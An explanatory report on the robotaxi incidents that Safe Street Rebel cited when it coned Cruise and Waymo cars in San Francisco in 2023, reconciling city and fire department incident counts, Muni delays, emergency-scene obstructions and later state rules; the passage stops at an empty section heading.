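# The robotaxi incidents Safe Street Rebel cited as reasons for coning

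## Safe Street Rebel's complaints and the sources of the incident records

Safe Street Rebel is an anonymous activist group in San Francisco that campaigns against cars and for walking, cycling and public transit. In July 2023 it urged people to disable robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Cruise, which belonged to the carmaker General Motors, and Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, ran most of the city's robotaxis at the time. Many of the cars had no human safety driver inside. The group justified its campaign largely by citing incidents in which the cars had blocked buses, fire engines and ordinary traffic. It kept a list of these incidents, and the city kept a separate log.

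Safe Street Rebel grew out of a dispute over the Great Highway, a coastal road that had become a car-free park in 2020. When the mayor brought cars back a year later, about 40 people cycled along it at 5 miles an hour in front of the traffic, and they repeated the ride every week. In Streetsblog San Francisco's *The Climate Emergency Demands Civil Disobedience* (2022), members described themselves as a group without leaders that decides by consensus and wants an end to "car dominance". The group already objected to all kinds of cars before it began targeting robotaxis.

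Coning works because a robotaxi with a cone on its hood turns on its flashing lights and stays put until someone comes to free it. A Safe Street Rebel member told the technology blog Disconnect that the group got the idea at Critical Mass, a mass bicycle ride, where some members saw a car disabled by a cone.

Safe Street Rebel announced a "Week of Cone" on July 5, 2023, ahead of a vote by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which permits commercial robotaxi passenger service in the state. Tech Brew (2023) reported that the CPUC had taken the vote off its late June agenda with a day's notice, citing "further review". The commission then set the vote for July 13. That week it postponed the vote again, to August 10. Curry (2023) reported in *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco* that a commissioner had asked for the delay and that the CPUC did not explain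 why. Safe Street Rebel called the delay a sign that its campaign was working. Pete Bigelow, a reporter at *Automotive News*, thought the reason was that the companies had not given the commission enough data.

On August 10 the commissioners voted 3-1 in the companies' favor, approving resolutions that let them collect fares. *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023) states that both companies could already carry passengers in driverless cars around the clock if they did not charge. The member who spoke to Disconnect therefore overstated the change in saying that the vote would allow passenger service at all hours "instead of just at night". The member also warned of unlimited fleets, and this was accurate. A city planner noted in *Driverless AV Experience in San Francisco* (Velez, 2023) that the approval set no limit on fleet size.

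### What the group objected to

*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reproduced Safe Street Rebel's July 5 post. The group wrote that Cruise and Waymo promised less traffic and fewer collisions, but that their cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, created more traffic and were a "surveillance nightmare". In the accompanying video, the group told people to check that a car was empty before coning it.

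The member who spoke to Disconnect also said that robotaxis blocked buses "basically every night", that San Franciscans had never consented to the experiment, and that the cars threatened the city's climate, transit and traffic-safety goals. The same member said the cars had blocked first responders 66 times so far in 2023. That misstates the figure, because the fire chief's 66 incidents went back to May 2022, by Taylor's account, and included cars that ran over hoses or drove into fire scenes. In KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, another member complained that robotaxis took resources away from public transportation.

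The group's web page listed demands and grievances. This report quotes the page from Slashdot's *Does 'Coning' Self-Driving Cars Protest Tech Industry Impacts?*, an August 2023 discussion on a technology news site. The group wanted the companies' unredacted safety data, a better system for reporting incidents, and a way for police to cite robotaxis that break traffic law. It also wanted studies of pollution and whether robotaxis would increase car use. It raised taxi drivers' fears for their jobs, and objected that the cars could not carry wheelchairs and did not pull up to the curb.

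Below this was a list of 266 robotaxi incidents, with links to news articles and social media posts. Slashdot reported that number for the page in August, so the count may have been different when the coning began in July. An NPR report published by KQED, *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, gives some idea of the contents. It describes "hundreds of near misses and blunders", including cars that ran red lights, blocked crosswalks and bike paths, or crowded by the dozen into a residential cul-de-sac. It also mentions a Waymo car that killed a dog, an incident the group used in its July video. Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans* reports that the car had a safety driver, so it was not driverless in the sense relevant to most of the city's complaints.

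A list like this can help show whether robotaxis blocked buses and fire engines, and roughly how often people noticed. The group's reasons also included objections to more cars and to cameras on every street, and the list cannot settle whether a city should accept either.

Cruise and Waymo rejected both the argument and the tactic. They told NPR that their cars were far safer than human drivers and had covered millions of driverless miles without a human death or life-threatening injury. A Waymo spokesperson told Mission Local (2023) that coning was vandalism and that the group misunderstood how the cars worked, while Cruise said coning risked causing congestion. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which manages the streets and runs the Muni buses and trains, shared many of the group's worries about stopped robotaxis, but it also refused to endorse anything that might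 stop more of them. Safe Street Rebel had rules to limit disruption, such as staying away from bus stops and the middle of intersections, but its members still left two cars standing in the middle of Steiner Street on the night Mission Local went along.

### When a cautious stop becomes a hazard

Much of the dispute concerns cars that stopped, and the city and the companies used different words for this.

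The city uses "unplanned stop" to mean a robotaxi halting unexpectedly in a travel lane and obstructing it. A stop at the curb or on private property does not count. The SFMTA explained the term in January 2023, when it objected to Cruise's expansion plans in its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023).

A minimal risk condition is the stopped state that a self-driving system defaults to when it cannot safely continue. Engineers design that fallback in advance, but the SFMTA argued that this does not make any particular stop a planned one. A car can reach a minimal risk condition at the curb without bothering anyone, and a Cruise manager, Jose Alvarado, told the CPUC in June 2023 that some of these events were a "nothing burger". A car can also block a lane without its operator classing the event as a minimal risk condition, since companies may define the term differently.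 City officials therefore wanted a test that did not depend on the companies' definitions. *Joint Post Workshop Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2023), by the SFMTA and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which handles congestion policy, proposed counting any unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds that needed human intervention, remote or in person, before the car could drive on, or that ended with someone removing the car.

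Cruise maintained that its unplanned stops were an appropriate and safe response. That may well be true for the car, but the stops could also block transit. On September 30, 2022, a northbound Cruise car at Carl and Cole streets narrowly missed a westbound N Judah light rail train and stopped across both tracks for about seven minutes, affecting 140 riders by the SFMTA's count. The agency thought a human driver who had made the same mistake would probably have backed up and let the train through. It also argued that a stop that averts a crash is poor evidence of safe driving if the car's own driving created the danger.

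A stopped robotaxi can also endanger people farther from the car. Callers told the city about drivers driving onto a sidewalk to get around a disabled one, and the SFMTA warned of abrupt lane changes, rear-end collisions and vehicles veering into bike lanes.

Ziwen Wan, a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that programmers make self-driving cars very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious, and that the cars may then fail to drive normally even where it is safe. Wan worked with open-source data and did not study Cruise or Waymo specifically, so this is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of what went wrong at Carl and Cole.

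### How the city built its log

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the CPUC decides whether they may carry passengers commercially. San Francisco could only file objections, which it needed evidence to support.

San Francisco's incident log began with 911 calls about driverless cars stuck in travel lanes, which managers in the city's Department of Emergency Management noticed in late May 2022. Other cases came from social media and the press. By spring 2023 the city was also counting reports from its own employees, according to SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023). SFCTA's *Transportation Authority Holds Autonomous Vehicle Hearing*, an account of an October 2023 hearing, lists calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line, as another source.

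A reported incident is an event the city learned of through one of these routes. The main types in SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023) were unplanned stops in travel lanes and erratic driving, such as failing to yield. A report is not a finding of fault, and city officials accepted that some reports did not warrant close evaluation.

The first total was 92 unique incidents between May 29 and December 31, 2022, most of them involving Cruise. The SFMTA mapped them as unplanned stops. Monthly reported incidents then rose from 24 in January 2023 and 29 in February to 93 in March and 87 in April. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), the city's presentation to the CPUC, reported almost 600 incidents from the start of driverless operations to August 7. On September 6 Velez put the total at more than 600.

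These figures are not strictly comparable. The 92 were unplanned stops. Velez described the 600-plus as interference with traffic, transit and emergency services, while Nicholson and colleagues gave their figure when asked about unexpected stops, although the log also held other kinds of event. If the counts are comparable, the city had published about 325 incidents through April 2023, which is closer to what Safe Street Rebel could have cited on July 5 than the 600 often cited in accounts of the coning. The remaining 275 or so would have been added between May and early August, at roughly the same rate as in March and April.

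### Why the city expected the true number to be higher

Nicholson and colleagues called the almost 600 incidents "likely a fraction" of the real number, partly because somebody had to see an incident and choose to report it. In 2022 Cruise's paid service ran from 10 pm to 6 am, when few people were on the streets to notice a stalled car.

Cruise and Waymo knew where their cars had stopped and for how long, but did not disclose it. They asked the CPUC to keep most of their detailed operating data confidential. Cruise even redacted the miles its cars had driven in commercial service, which outsiders needed to calculate an incident rate. Cruise also declined to meet with the SFMTA to go through the transit incidents in detail.

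As of June 2023, no California regulator required companies to report unplanned stops. State crash reporting was also incomplete, because the CPUC did not require crash reports for driving under its pilot permits and the DMV did not require them for driving under its commercial deployment permits. Federal regulators did collect crash reports, but the federal, DMV and CPUC records showed significantly different numbers of crashes for the same periods. Even required reports could be hard to believe. For the quarter ending in February 2023, Cruise reported no pickups or drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb, although city officials thought the companies normally stopped in the travel lane.

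The CPUC's staff had proposed monthly reporting that would include minimal risk conditions, and the commission held a workshop on new data rules on June 22. Robotaxi companies objected to the cost and difficulty. Allison Drutchas of Waymo said the company had nothing that matched the proposal and would have to develop it. The city was unconvinced, replying that 920 of its own transit vehicles had a system that saves video whenever it detects hard braking or other signs of bad driving, and that the companies surely had similar tools. At the workshop, the SFMTA's Julia Friedlander argued in *San Francisco Near Term Priority Metrics & Data Uses* (2023) that the CPUC should collect and evaluate safety data before approving expansion, and called the planned order of events "backwards".

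The case for an undercount is strong, but it does not establish how large the undercount was. The trend is also uncertain, because reports can rise when cars fail more often, when companies run more of them (Waymo expanded its driverless driving in 2023), or when more people are watching. The Week of Cone drew attention to robotaxis, and one of the group's posts got about 4.6 million views. Coning also stops cars in the road, so the log could include some stoppages the group caused after July 5, which the published totals do not list separately.

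### Two lists with shared sources

The group's 266 incidents and the city's 600 do not independently confirm each other, because the group linked to news stories and social media posts and the city drew on both. One event could easily enter both lists. For example, the SFMTA's January filing illustrated three Muni delays with photographs, two from social media and one from a local television station. One of the photographs showed the Cruise car across the tracks at Carl and Cole.

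So the two totals cannot be added together, and a case that appears in both may be based on a single photograph. The parts of the city's log that did not come from the internet are better corroboration. These are 911 calls from people stuck behind the cars and written reports from employees, especially firefighters, who had to deal with them.

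## Robotaxis in the way of fire crews and ambulances

San Francisco firefighters described incidents involving robotaxis in Unusual Occurrence reports. In June 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department (SFFD) gave these reports their own name, "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". The reports give only the firefighters' side, but Connecticut Public (2023) noted that Cruise and Waymo acknowledged the incidents.

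### Five kinds of interference

Nicholson and colleagues sorted the incidents into five categories for the CPUC. Two involve stopped cars that obstruct a crew on its way to an emergency or the entrance of a fire station. The other three involve moving cars that intrude on an operation, hit or nearly hit people or equipment, or drive unpredictably near a scene. The presentation does not assign individual reports to categories, and several would fit more than one.

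In a typical case of blocked travel, on March 21, 2023, an oncoming Waymo car turned in front of a fire engine that had its lights and siren on along Palou Street and stopped for about a minute, according to Mission Local (2023), which published 55 of the reports that August. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, a Los Angeles Times story from June 2023, describes a robotaxi that sat in a one-way street until a fire truck backed up and took another route to a burning building. In a better-known but weaker case, a Cruise car blocked one lane in front of emergency crews after a mass shooting in the Mission District on June 9, leaving another lane open. The SFFD said that the same thing on a narrower street could have been "catastrophic". Cruise insisted that the car had behaved properly, although SFist (2023) pointed to a video in which someone shouts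 that it is blocking emergency crews and the car does not appear to move.

Waymo cars twice blocked Engine 2 from leaving its station on Powell Street. On June 5, one delayed it for more than two minutes during a serious emergency call. On June 7, Waymo's remote staff took more than eight minutes to put the second car into manual mode so that it could move. It is unclear whether the engine had a call waiting the second time. Firehouse also reports that two blocked firehouse driveways forced another station to send an ambulance to a medical emergency.

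In the best-known incident, a Cruise car kept rolling toward firefighters and their hoses at a fire on Hayes Street until one firefighter, after shouting at it and banging on its hood, smashed a window to make it stop. Mission Local (2023), which published the first 15 or so reports on May 1, dates this to January 22, while SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023) gives January 23. On February 9, a Waymo car crept toward a charged hose at the scene of an explosion in the Sunset District and kept coming after a police officer lit a flare in front of it.

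On March 21, during a windstorm, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape on Clay Street and into downed Muni wires. The wires caught on the equipment on their roofs, and the cars continued uphill until the tension stopped them. According to the city's filing, only one of the cars was entangled. The wires were dead, but the firefighter who wrote the report pointed out that live ones would have been much more dangerous, and that the car had not recognized the wire even after hitting it.

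On May 9 a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose in front of the Powell Street station, and a fire official put the damage at several thousand dollars. On June 12 a Cruise car headed straight for a firefighter who was guiding Engine 18 as it backed up on Lincoln Way. The firefighter had to get out of the way, and the engine, now without a guide, hit a parked car.

On July 28, firefighters at Station 5 put a cone on the hood of a Cruise robotaxi "in the name of safety" after it drove dangerously close to their truck. A Cruise representative asked them to remove the cone so that the company could move the car remotely, but the firefighter in charge left it on until someone came in person.

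That was three weeks after Safe Street Rebel's video, so it could not have been among the group's reasons. The Hayes Street and Muni wire incidents were public by May 1. The Engine 2 reports predate the Week of Cone, but Mission Local did not publish them until August.

### Clearing a stopped car

A blockage on Pine Street on the evening of April 26, 2023 shows why these stops were so hard to clear. A driverless Cruise car stopped just behind a parked fire truck. The firefighters had to leave their work and, by their own account, poke and prod the car and pound on its windows until one rolled down. One of them then talked by radio to a Cruise employee, who apologized for the "inconvenience" and said a team was working on moving the car, but it still did not move right away. The firefighter told the employee that the delay could have been a matter of life and death if someone had needed the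 truck for a rescue.

When remote staff cannot get a car moving, the company has to send someone to drive it away. A call for help could therefore involve a firefighter, a 911 dispatcher, the company's customer service, a remote adviser and a field worker. A firefighter can get a human driver to move by making eye contact and waving. If a robotaxi does not respond to gestures, the firefighter has to find someone elsewhere who can instruct it, and then explain the scene to that person.

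Help from company staff could also fail. On May 9 a Waymo car stopped behind a fire truck that was backing into its station on Webster Street. A firefighter leaned in through the window to talk to a Waymo attendant, who said that neither of them could move the car. The window rolled up mid-conversation, and the crew drove around the block to let the car out. When the city reviewed sample incidents with Cruise and Waymo, both companies cited mistakes by their remote advisers, according to Nicholson and colleagues. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated these jobs and found that standards and qualifications for them still varied widely between companies.

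### Reconciling the counts

Several totals circulated in the summer of 2023:

| Date of count | Number | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 31 | 18 | Written SFFD reports summarized in a city filing | SFMTA |
| June | At least 39 | Reports since January 1 | Firehouse |
| Early July | 66 | Incidents since May 2022 | Taylor |
| August 7 | About 50 | Written reports in 2023 | Nicholson and colleagues |
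| August 8 | 55 | Written reports, apparently all from 2023 | Mission Local |

These figures are compatible if the 66 includes 2022. The total for 2023 was 39 reports in June and about 50 in early August, so it was probably in the low or middle 40s when the coning began. A little over 20 of the 66 would then date from 2022. That number is approximate because Chief Jeanine Nicholson was counting incidents and the other totals are of written reports.

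The Safe Street Rebel member's figure of 66 for 2023 was too high by about half. Even on August 8, a month after the Week of Cone began, the department had only 55 reports.

The real number of encounters could still have been above 66, since crews did not report every one. Fire department leaders told the city that the 18 reports in its May filing were a subset of the incidents. One April 26 report included a complaint that many more went unreported, and another note read "Number 3 today!" As with the city's log, though, better record-keeping may have accounted for part of the rise, as Mission Local noted.

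The reports were few compared with the department's workload, which Nicholson put at 160,000 calls a year. That works out to roughly one robotaxi report for every 1,750 calls between January 1 and August 8. There is no matching count of human drivers who blocked fire engines, so the reports cannot show that robotaxis were worse per mile than other cars. They do show a kind of obstruction that crews could not clear by waving. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in July that San Francisco could handle "several thousand" of the company's cars, perhaps ten times as many as it then had, and the same failure rate would have mattered much more in a fleet of that size.

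### The fire chief and the companies

Nicholson said that she was not against the technology, but that robotaxis were "not ready for prime time" and the companies should fix the problems before expanding. She argued that even a short blockage can do harm because a fire can double in size in a minute. She acknowledged in June 2023 that robotaxis had not yet killed or injured anyone by interfering with her crews, and told the television station KGO that the city had been lucky.

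The companies responded partly with training. Waymo told the CPUC in August that it had trained 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them from San Francisco's police and fire departments, and that it had a dedicated phone line and a QR code for reaching its staff. Cruise had held in-person sessions and made videos. In one 19-minute video, Cruise repeatedly told emergency crews to call a phone number, and at the end it showed firefighters sawing up a disabled car.

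The SFFD thought this training put the burden on fire crews instead of the companies. Each company ran its own training, with no common standard, and it did not address the problems crews were having. "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," Nicholson told the CPUC. Her department wanted the cars to recognize caution tape, cones and wires, and the companies to keep them away from emergency scenes. Training could shorten a blockage but not prevent one, because a firefighter who knew which number to call still had to stop and call it.

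Cruise said it was constantly improving its technology and kept communication open with first responders. Fire officials who had dealt with the companies told Mission Local that company representatives were good to work with, though one added that "they do not have a good product". By October both companies had reported software improvements, and the city had begun sending them electronic notices of where firefighters were working and how far away to stay. SFCTA considered it too early to tell whether any of these changes worked.

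### The ambulance and the fire truck in August

The two most serious accusations came after the Week of Cone, and also after the CPUC's vote of August 10.

On the night of August 14, paramedics were treating a pedestrian with life-threatening injuries on a four-lane, one-way street. According to the SFFD report described in Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died*, two Cruise cars were stopped in two of the lanes, and a police vehicle in another lane had to move before the ambulance could leave. According to the report, the delay, "no matter how minimal", contributed to a poor outcome for the patient, who died.

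Cruise denied this, saying that the ambulance had a clear path, which another ambulance used, and that the ambulance left as soon as the patient was on board. Footage provided to the New York Times showed the ambulance maneuvering around a Cruise car about 90 seconds after the crew had loaded the patient. That is hard to reconcile with an immediate departure, and the evidence supports a short delay with a Cruise car in the way. But it does not support the claim that robotaxis killed someone, because it does not establish that they caused the whole 90 seconds or that the patient would otherwise have lived.

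There was less to dispute on August 17, when a Cruise car and a fire truck on its way to an emergency collided in the Tenderloin and the car's passenger went to the hospital. *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off* (Hetzner, 2023) quotes Cruise's San Francisco manager, Greg Dieterich, as saying that the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder for the car to predict. That may explain the error, but it is a weak defense, because fire trucks may break ordinary traffic rules on the way to an emergency, and California law requires other vehicles to yield to them when their lights and sirens are on. Cruise agreed with state officials to halve its San Francisco fleet while they investigated.

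### Waymo and the fire department in 2025 and 2026

Cruise no longer ran robotaxis in San Francisco by 2025, so the later complaints concern Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on the SFFD's behalf, describes an incident on June 8, 2025. The city sent several messages asking robotaxi companies to avoid an area. Dispatchers then spent 38 minutes over five calls to Waymo's first responder hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

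The same filing describes three cases from December 20, 2025, when a power outage stalled Waymo cars across the city. Firefighters at the burning substation that had caused the outage had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Another stopped an ambulance near Natoma and 7th streets and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city's first message to stay away. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

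Waymo's procedure for moving a stuck car has improved since 2023, at least on paper. If hand signals fail and remote staff cannot move the car, Waymo can now release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. This is faster than waiting for a field worker, but it still takes a firefighter off other work. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized for the disruption and agreed that the city relied too much on first responders to move Waymo's cars. It blamed a surge in requests for remote help and described changes to its software, its hotline training and how it ranked urgent problems. SFCTA reported that Waymo would not disclose how many remote operators it had for each car.

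In July 2026, Mariano Elias of the SFFD told ABC7 San Francisco that the department had 31 internal reports on robotaxis (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). He didn't say what period they covered, so the figure can't be compared with the 55 reports from 2023. He said fire engines still end up "nose to nose" with Waymo cars that detect the siren and stop where they are, and that the QR codes for reporting a blockage work only some of the time. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had seen improvements over the past couple of years, but that the companies needed to do better.

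The problem had also spread beyond San Francisco. That month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, told developers in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases". Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation and that Waymo declined to comment.

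### What the state now requires near emergencies

California has since adopted much of what the SFFD asked for in 2023. The department backed AB 1777, a state law on robotaxis and emergency scenes, according to Police1. The California DMV followed with detailed rules in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local emergency officials can now declare a temporary exclusion zone electronically. Robotaxis may not enter the zone, and the company has two minutes to direct any inside to leave. Companies must also answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. The Washington Times (2026) reported that these duties would begin on July 1, 2026. The rules also require companies to support first responder training, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to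 Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The two-minute rule is somewhat ambiguous. Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* describes it as a deadline for the car to detour or leave, but the DMV's wording refers to the company directing its cars to leave, and a stalled car may not be able to do so. An exclusion zone also does little to help a fire engine that meets a robotaxi on the way to a fire or in the station's driveway. The override and the 30-second answer are more useful in those cases.

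The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate a zone. In November 2026, it ordered Waymo off California freeways over a different hazard, after encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

California will also fine companies for blockages, but only after 30 minutes, Moon (2026) reported in October in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Near Redwood City in August 2025, a highway patrol officer needed about half an hour to get into and move a driverless car stranded by a grass fire, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco that December would probably have qualified for a fine,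 but the eight minutes that Engine 2 spent stuck in its station in June 2023 would not have.

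## Stalled cars, blocked buses and collisions

Most of the incidents in San Francisco's log involved no emergency. In these, a robotaxi stopped in a lane or drove somewhere it should not have, and bus riders, cyclists and other drivers had to deal with it.

### Where the 2022 stops happened

SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023) maps the first 92 incidents, from late May to December 2022. Of these, 88% were on streets with Muni service, 60% were on the city's bike network and 19% were in intersections. About 70% were on the High Injury Network, the 12% of the city's streets that account for more than 68% of its severe and fatal crashes. These categories overlap. Stops lasted from a few minutes to hours. In 15% of the reported cases, several Cruise cars stopped together and blocked more than one lane and direction of travel.

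The 70% and 12% figures don't show that Cruise cars failed especially often on dangerous streets, because the 12% is a share of the city's streets, not of Cruise's driving. If the cars drove 88% of their miles on Muni streets, stops spread evenly along their routes would also put 88% of the incidents there. The city could not check how much of the driving was on these streets, because Cruise kept even its mileage by zip code confidential. Busy streets also have more witnesses, and five stalled cars are more likely to prompt a 911 call than one, so the reports probably overstate the share of incidents on main streets and the share involving clusters of cars.

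Of 231 Cruise incidents in SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023), 81% happened between 7 pm and 7 am. City officials could not tell whether this was because the cars had more trouble in the dark, had more trouble while carrying passengers, or drove more at night.

Whatever the reason, most of the reported stops were in places where a stopped car could hold up a bus.

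### Delays on Muni

The SFMTA worked out what three stops in September 2022 did to its riders, including the near miss with a train at Carl and Cole streets:

| Date | Place | Length of blockage or delay | Riders on board | SFMTA's estimate for rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 22, 10:10 pm | O'Farrell Street near Franklin | About 21 minutes | 19 | 3,000 |
| September 23, 9:07 pm | Mission Street near 29th | At least 13 minutes | 45 | 6,000 |
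| September 30, late evening | Carl and Cole streets | About 7 minutes | 140 | 2,700 |

On Mission Street, five Cruise cars stopped close together and left a bus no way through. Two were in the bus lane, two in the lane beside it, and one across the double yellow line in the oncoming lane. On O'Farrell Street, the SFMTA found no legitimate reason for the Cruise car to be in the bus lane, and it sent the delayed bus back to the yard. Cruise cars then blocked rail cars at least three more times before late January 2023, for 9 to 18 minutes.

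The rush-hour estimates are much less reliable than the counts of riders on board. Each is roughly a tenth of the daily ridership on the lines involved, so the SFMTA seems to have counted nearly everyone who might use those lines at a busy time. It estimated that only about 100 riders on Mission Street and 180 at Carl and Cole would be directly caught in a daytime stop.

Still, the people on board are not the only ones who lose time. The SFMTA described three kinds of harm:

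- Riders on the blocked bus or train arrive late.
- People farther along the line wait longer, both for that vehicle and for any stuck behind it.
- The whole line becomes irregular. A long gap opens ahead of the late vehicle, more people gather at each stop, and it loses more time picking them up. The vehicles behind it catch up and run in a bunch.

The third kind of harm can last long after the robotaxi has gone. The SFMTA cited a case study of the Market Street Subway, a tunnel that several Muni rail lines share, in which one 15-minute delay could cause 2.5 hours of residual congestion, or 10 train-hours of delay. That is equivalent to 40 trains each running 15 minutes late. The N Judah runs on the street at Carl and Cole before entering this tunnel, so a robotaxi there could cause a gap in service underground.

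No Cruise car is known to have caused a delay on that scale. The stop at Carl and Cole directly affected one train, late at night, for less than half the 15 minutes in the case study. The 2.5 hours is better read as a warning of what could happen once the companies ran large fleets at rush hour.

The record also doesn't fully support the Safe Street Rebel member's claim that robotaxis blocked buses "basically every night". By March and April 2023 the city was receiving about three incident reports a day, which is good evidence of some kind of trouble every night. But many of those reports did not involve a bus, and the city did not publish a count of the ones that did.

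### Collisions and intrusions

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car rear-ended a Muni bus on Haight Street, which led to a recall of 300 Cruise vehicles. The size of the recall illustrates city officials' existing argument that robotaxis in a fleet run largely the same driving software, so if one makes an error, the others would probably make it in the same situation.

A stopped robotaxi can also cause a crash between other cars. On March 10, two human-driven cars collided near Shrader and Oak streets as they tried to pass a disabled Cruise car.

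Waymo had few reported incidents in 2022, but the number grew as it did more driverless driving. SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023) describes a Waymo car that drove into a construction site on January 13 and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. On May 9, a parking enforcement employee saw another Waymo car use a bus lane on Mission Street and fail to turn right where a sign required it.

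In a presentation on driverless cars, Velez listed the death of a dog hit by a Waymo car. This is a weaker example of the particular risks of an empty car, because the dog died even though a safety driver was in a position to brake.

### One reported incident per 6,700 miles

Velez also reported that by September 2023 Cruise had driven about 3 million miles in San Francisco and Waymo about 1 million, and that the city had logged more than 600 incidents. That works out to roughly one reported incident every 6,700 miles. The average American drives 13,476 miles a year, so a person with the same rate would have about two reported incidents a year.

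The true rate was probably higher than one per 6,700 miles, given the likely undercount, but that lower bound is rough because some reports may not have reflected a real problem and the mileage is uncertain. In October, SFCTA put the mileage at 7 million for 2022 alone and cited media reports of 5 million miles per company to date. Those totals almost certainly include miles with a safety driver, since Cruise claimed only a little over 1 million driverless miles in the city as late as May 2023. Using 10 million miles would give one incident per 16,700 miles, but 4 million is the better match because the city's log was about driverless cars.

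The bigger problem, as with the fire department's reports, is that there is no matching log for human drivers, who also double-park, break down and block bus lanes. Velez put all driving in San Francisco at about 6 million miles a day. At the robotaxi rate, that much driving would produce 900 reported incidents daily. Human drivers could easily block lanes more often than that, but few people call 911 about a double-parked van, so the comparison cannot show which kind of driver obstructs traffic more per mile.

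### Why fewer crashes do not settle the complaint

Cruise and Waymo preferred to talk about crashes. Cruise said that its cars had caused 92% fewer collisions than the human drivers of a General Motors ride-hailing service in San Francisco, according to The Frisc, a local news site. The CPUC's staff also thought Cruise had a good safety record, because it had reported only five collisions and no injuries under its commercial permit.

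City officials replied that Cruise had driven just 87,283 miles under that permit, averaging one collision every 17,500 miles. They also found four injury crashes in the roughly 790,000 miles Cruise drove under all its permits between June and November 2022. That is 506 per 100 million miles, 6.3 times the national average of 80 injuries.

This comparison is weak too. With only four crashes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 140 to 1,300 by chance alone. Nearly half the miles were driven with a safety driver, the count included crashes that other drivers may have caused, and the national average covers freeways as well as dense city streets. The city called its analysis preliminary. The analysis was a fair reason to question the phrase "good safety record", but it did not establish that Cruise drove worse than people.

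Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought it was too early for the companies to claim victory. He told The Frisc that federal regulators base fatality rates on at least 300 million miles, while Cruise and Waymo had about 5 million each in spring 2023, including testing with a human behind the wheel. Koopman compared their claims to taking the gold medal after setting a record pace in the first mile of a marathon.

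The evidence for Waymo has become much stronger since then. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's role in the analysis is a reason for some caution, but the reductions are large and the mileage is more than ten times what Koopman criticized.

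That is a good argument for allowing Waymo cars on the road, and a serious injury matters far more than a late bus. But the argument does not address complaints about obstruction, because a car can block a lane for 20 minutes without hitting anyone. Stopping as a precaution may even make a collision less likely while causing more obstruction.

Crash reports also leave out near misses. On August 14, 2023, a Cruise car accelerated toward two women and two children in a crosswalk on Scott Street, braked briefly and swerved around them. City officials showed a video of the encounter at a hearing that October and pointed out that neither state nor federal regulators collected data on such incidents. The March crash between two cars passing a disabled robotaxi might not have appeared in Cruise's record either, since the robotaxi was not in the collision.

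### The end of Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in downtown San Francisco, and a Cruise car then dragged her 20 feet along the street. On October 24, the DMV took away Cruise's permission to run driverless cars. The Frisc reported that Cruise's failure to give regulators the full video finally prompted the decision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. These events all happened after July 2023, so Safe Street Rebel could not have cited them as reasons for coning at that time.

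The city logged fewer incidents after Cruise left. The SFMTA counted 877 in 2023, with a peak of 200 in August, the month the state approved unlimited service, and 10 in November. Cruise's absence must explain most of that drop, but Waymo's count had also fallen, from about 30 a month in the spring to at most 10. The SFMTA's Julia Friedlander thought it reasonable to believe that Waymo was "doing a better job", though she said that neither the city nor its regulators had the data to judge clearly. People may also have lost interest in reporting robotaxis.

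### Mass stalls in 2025 and 2026

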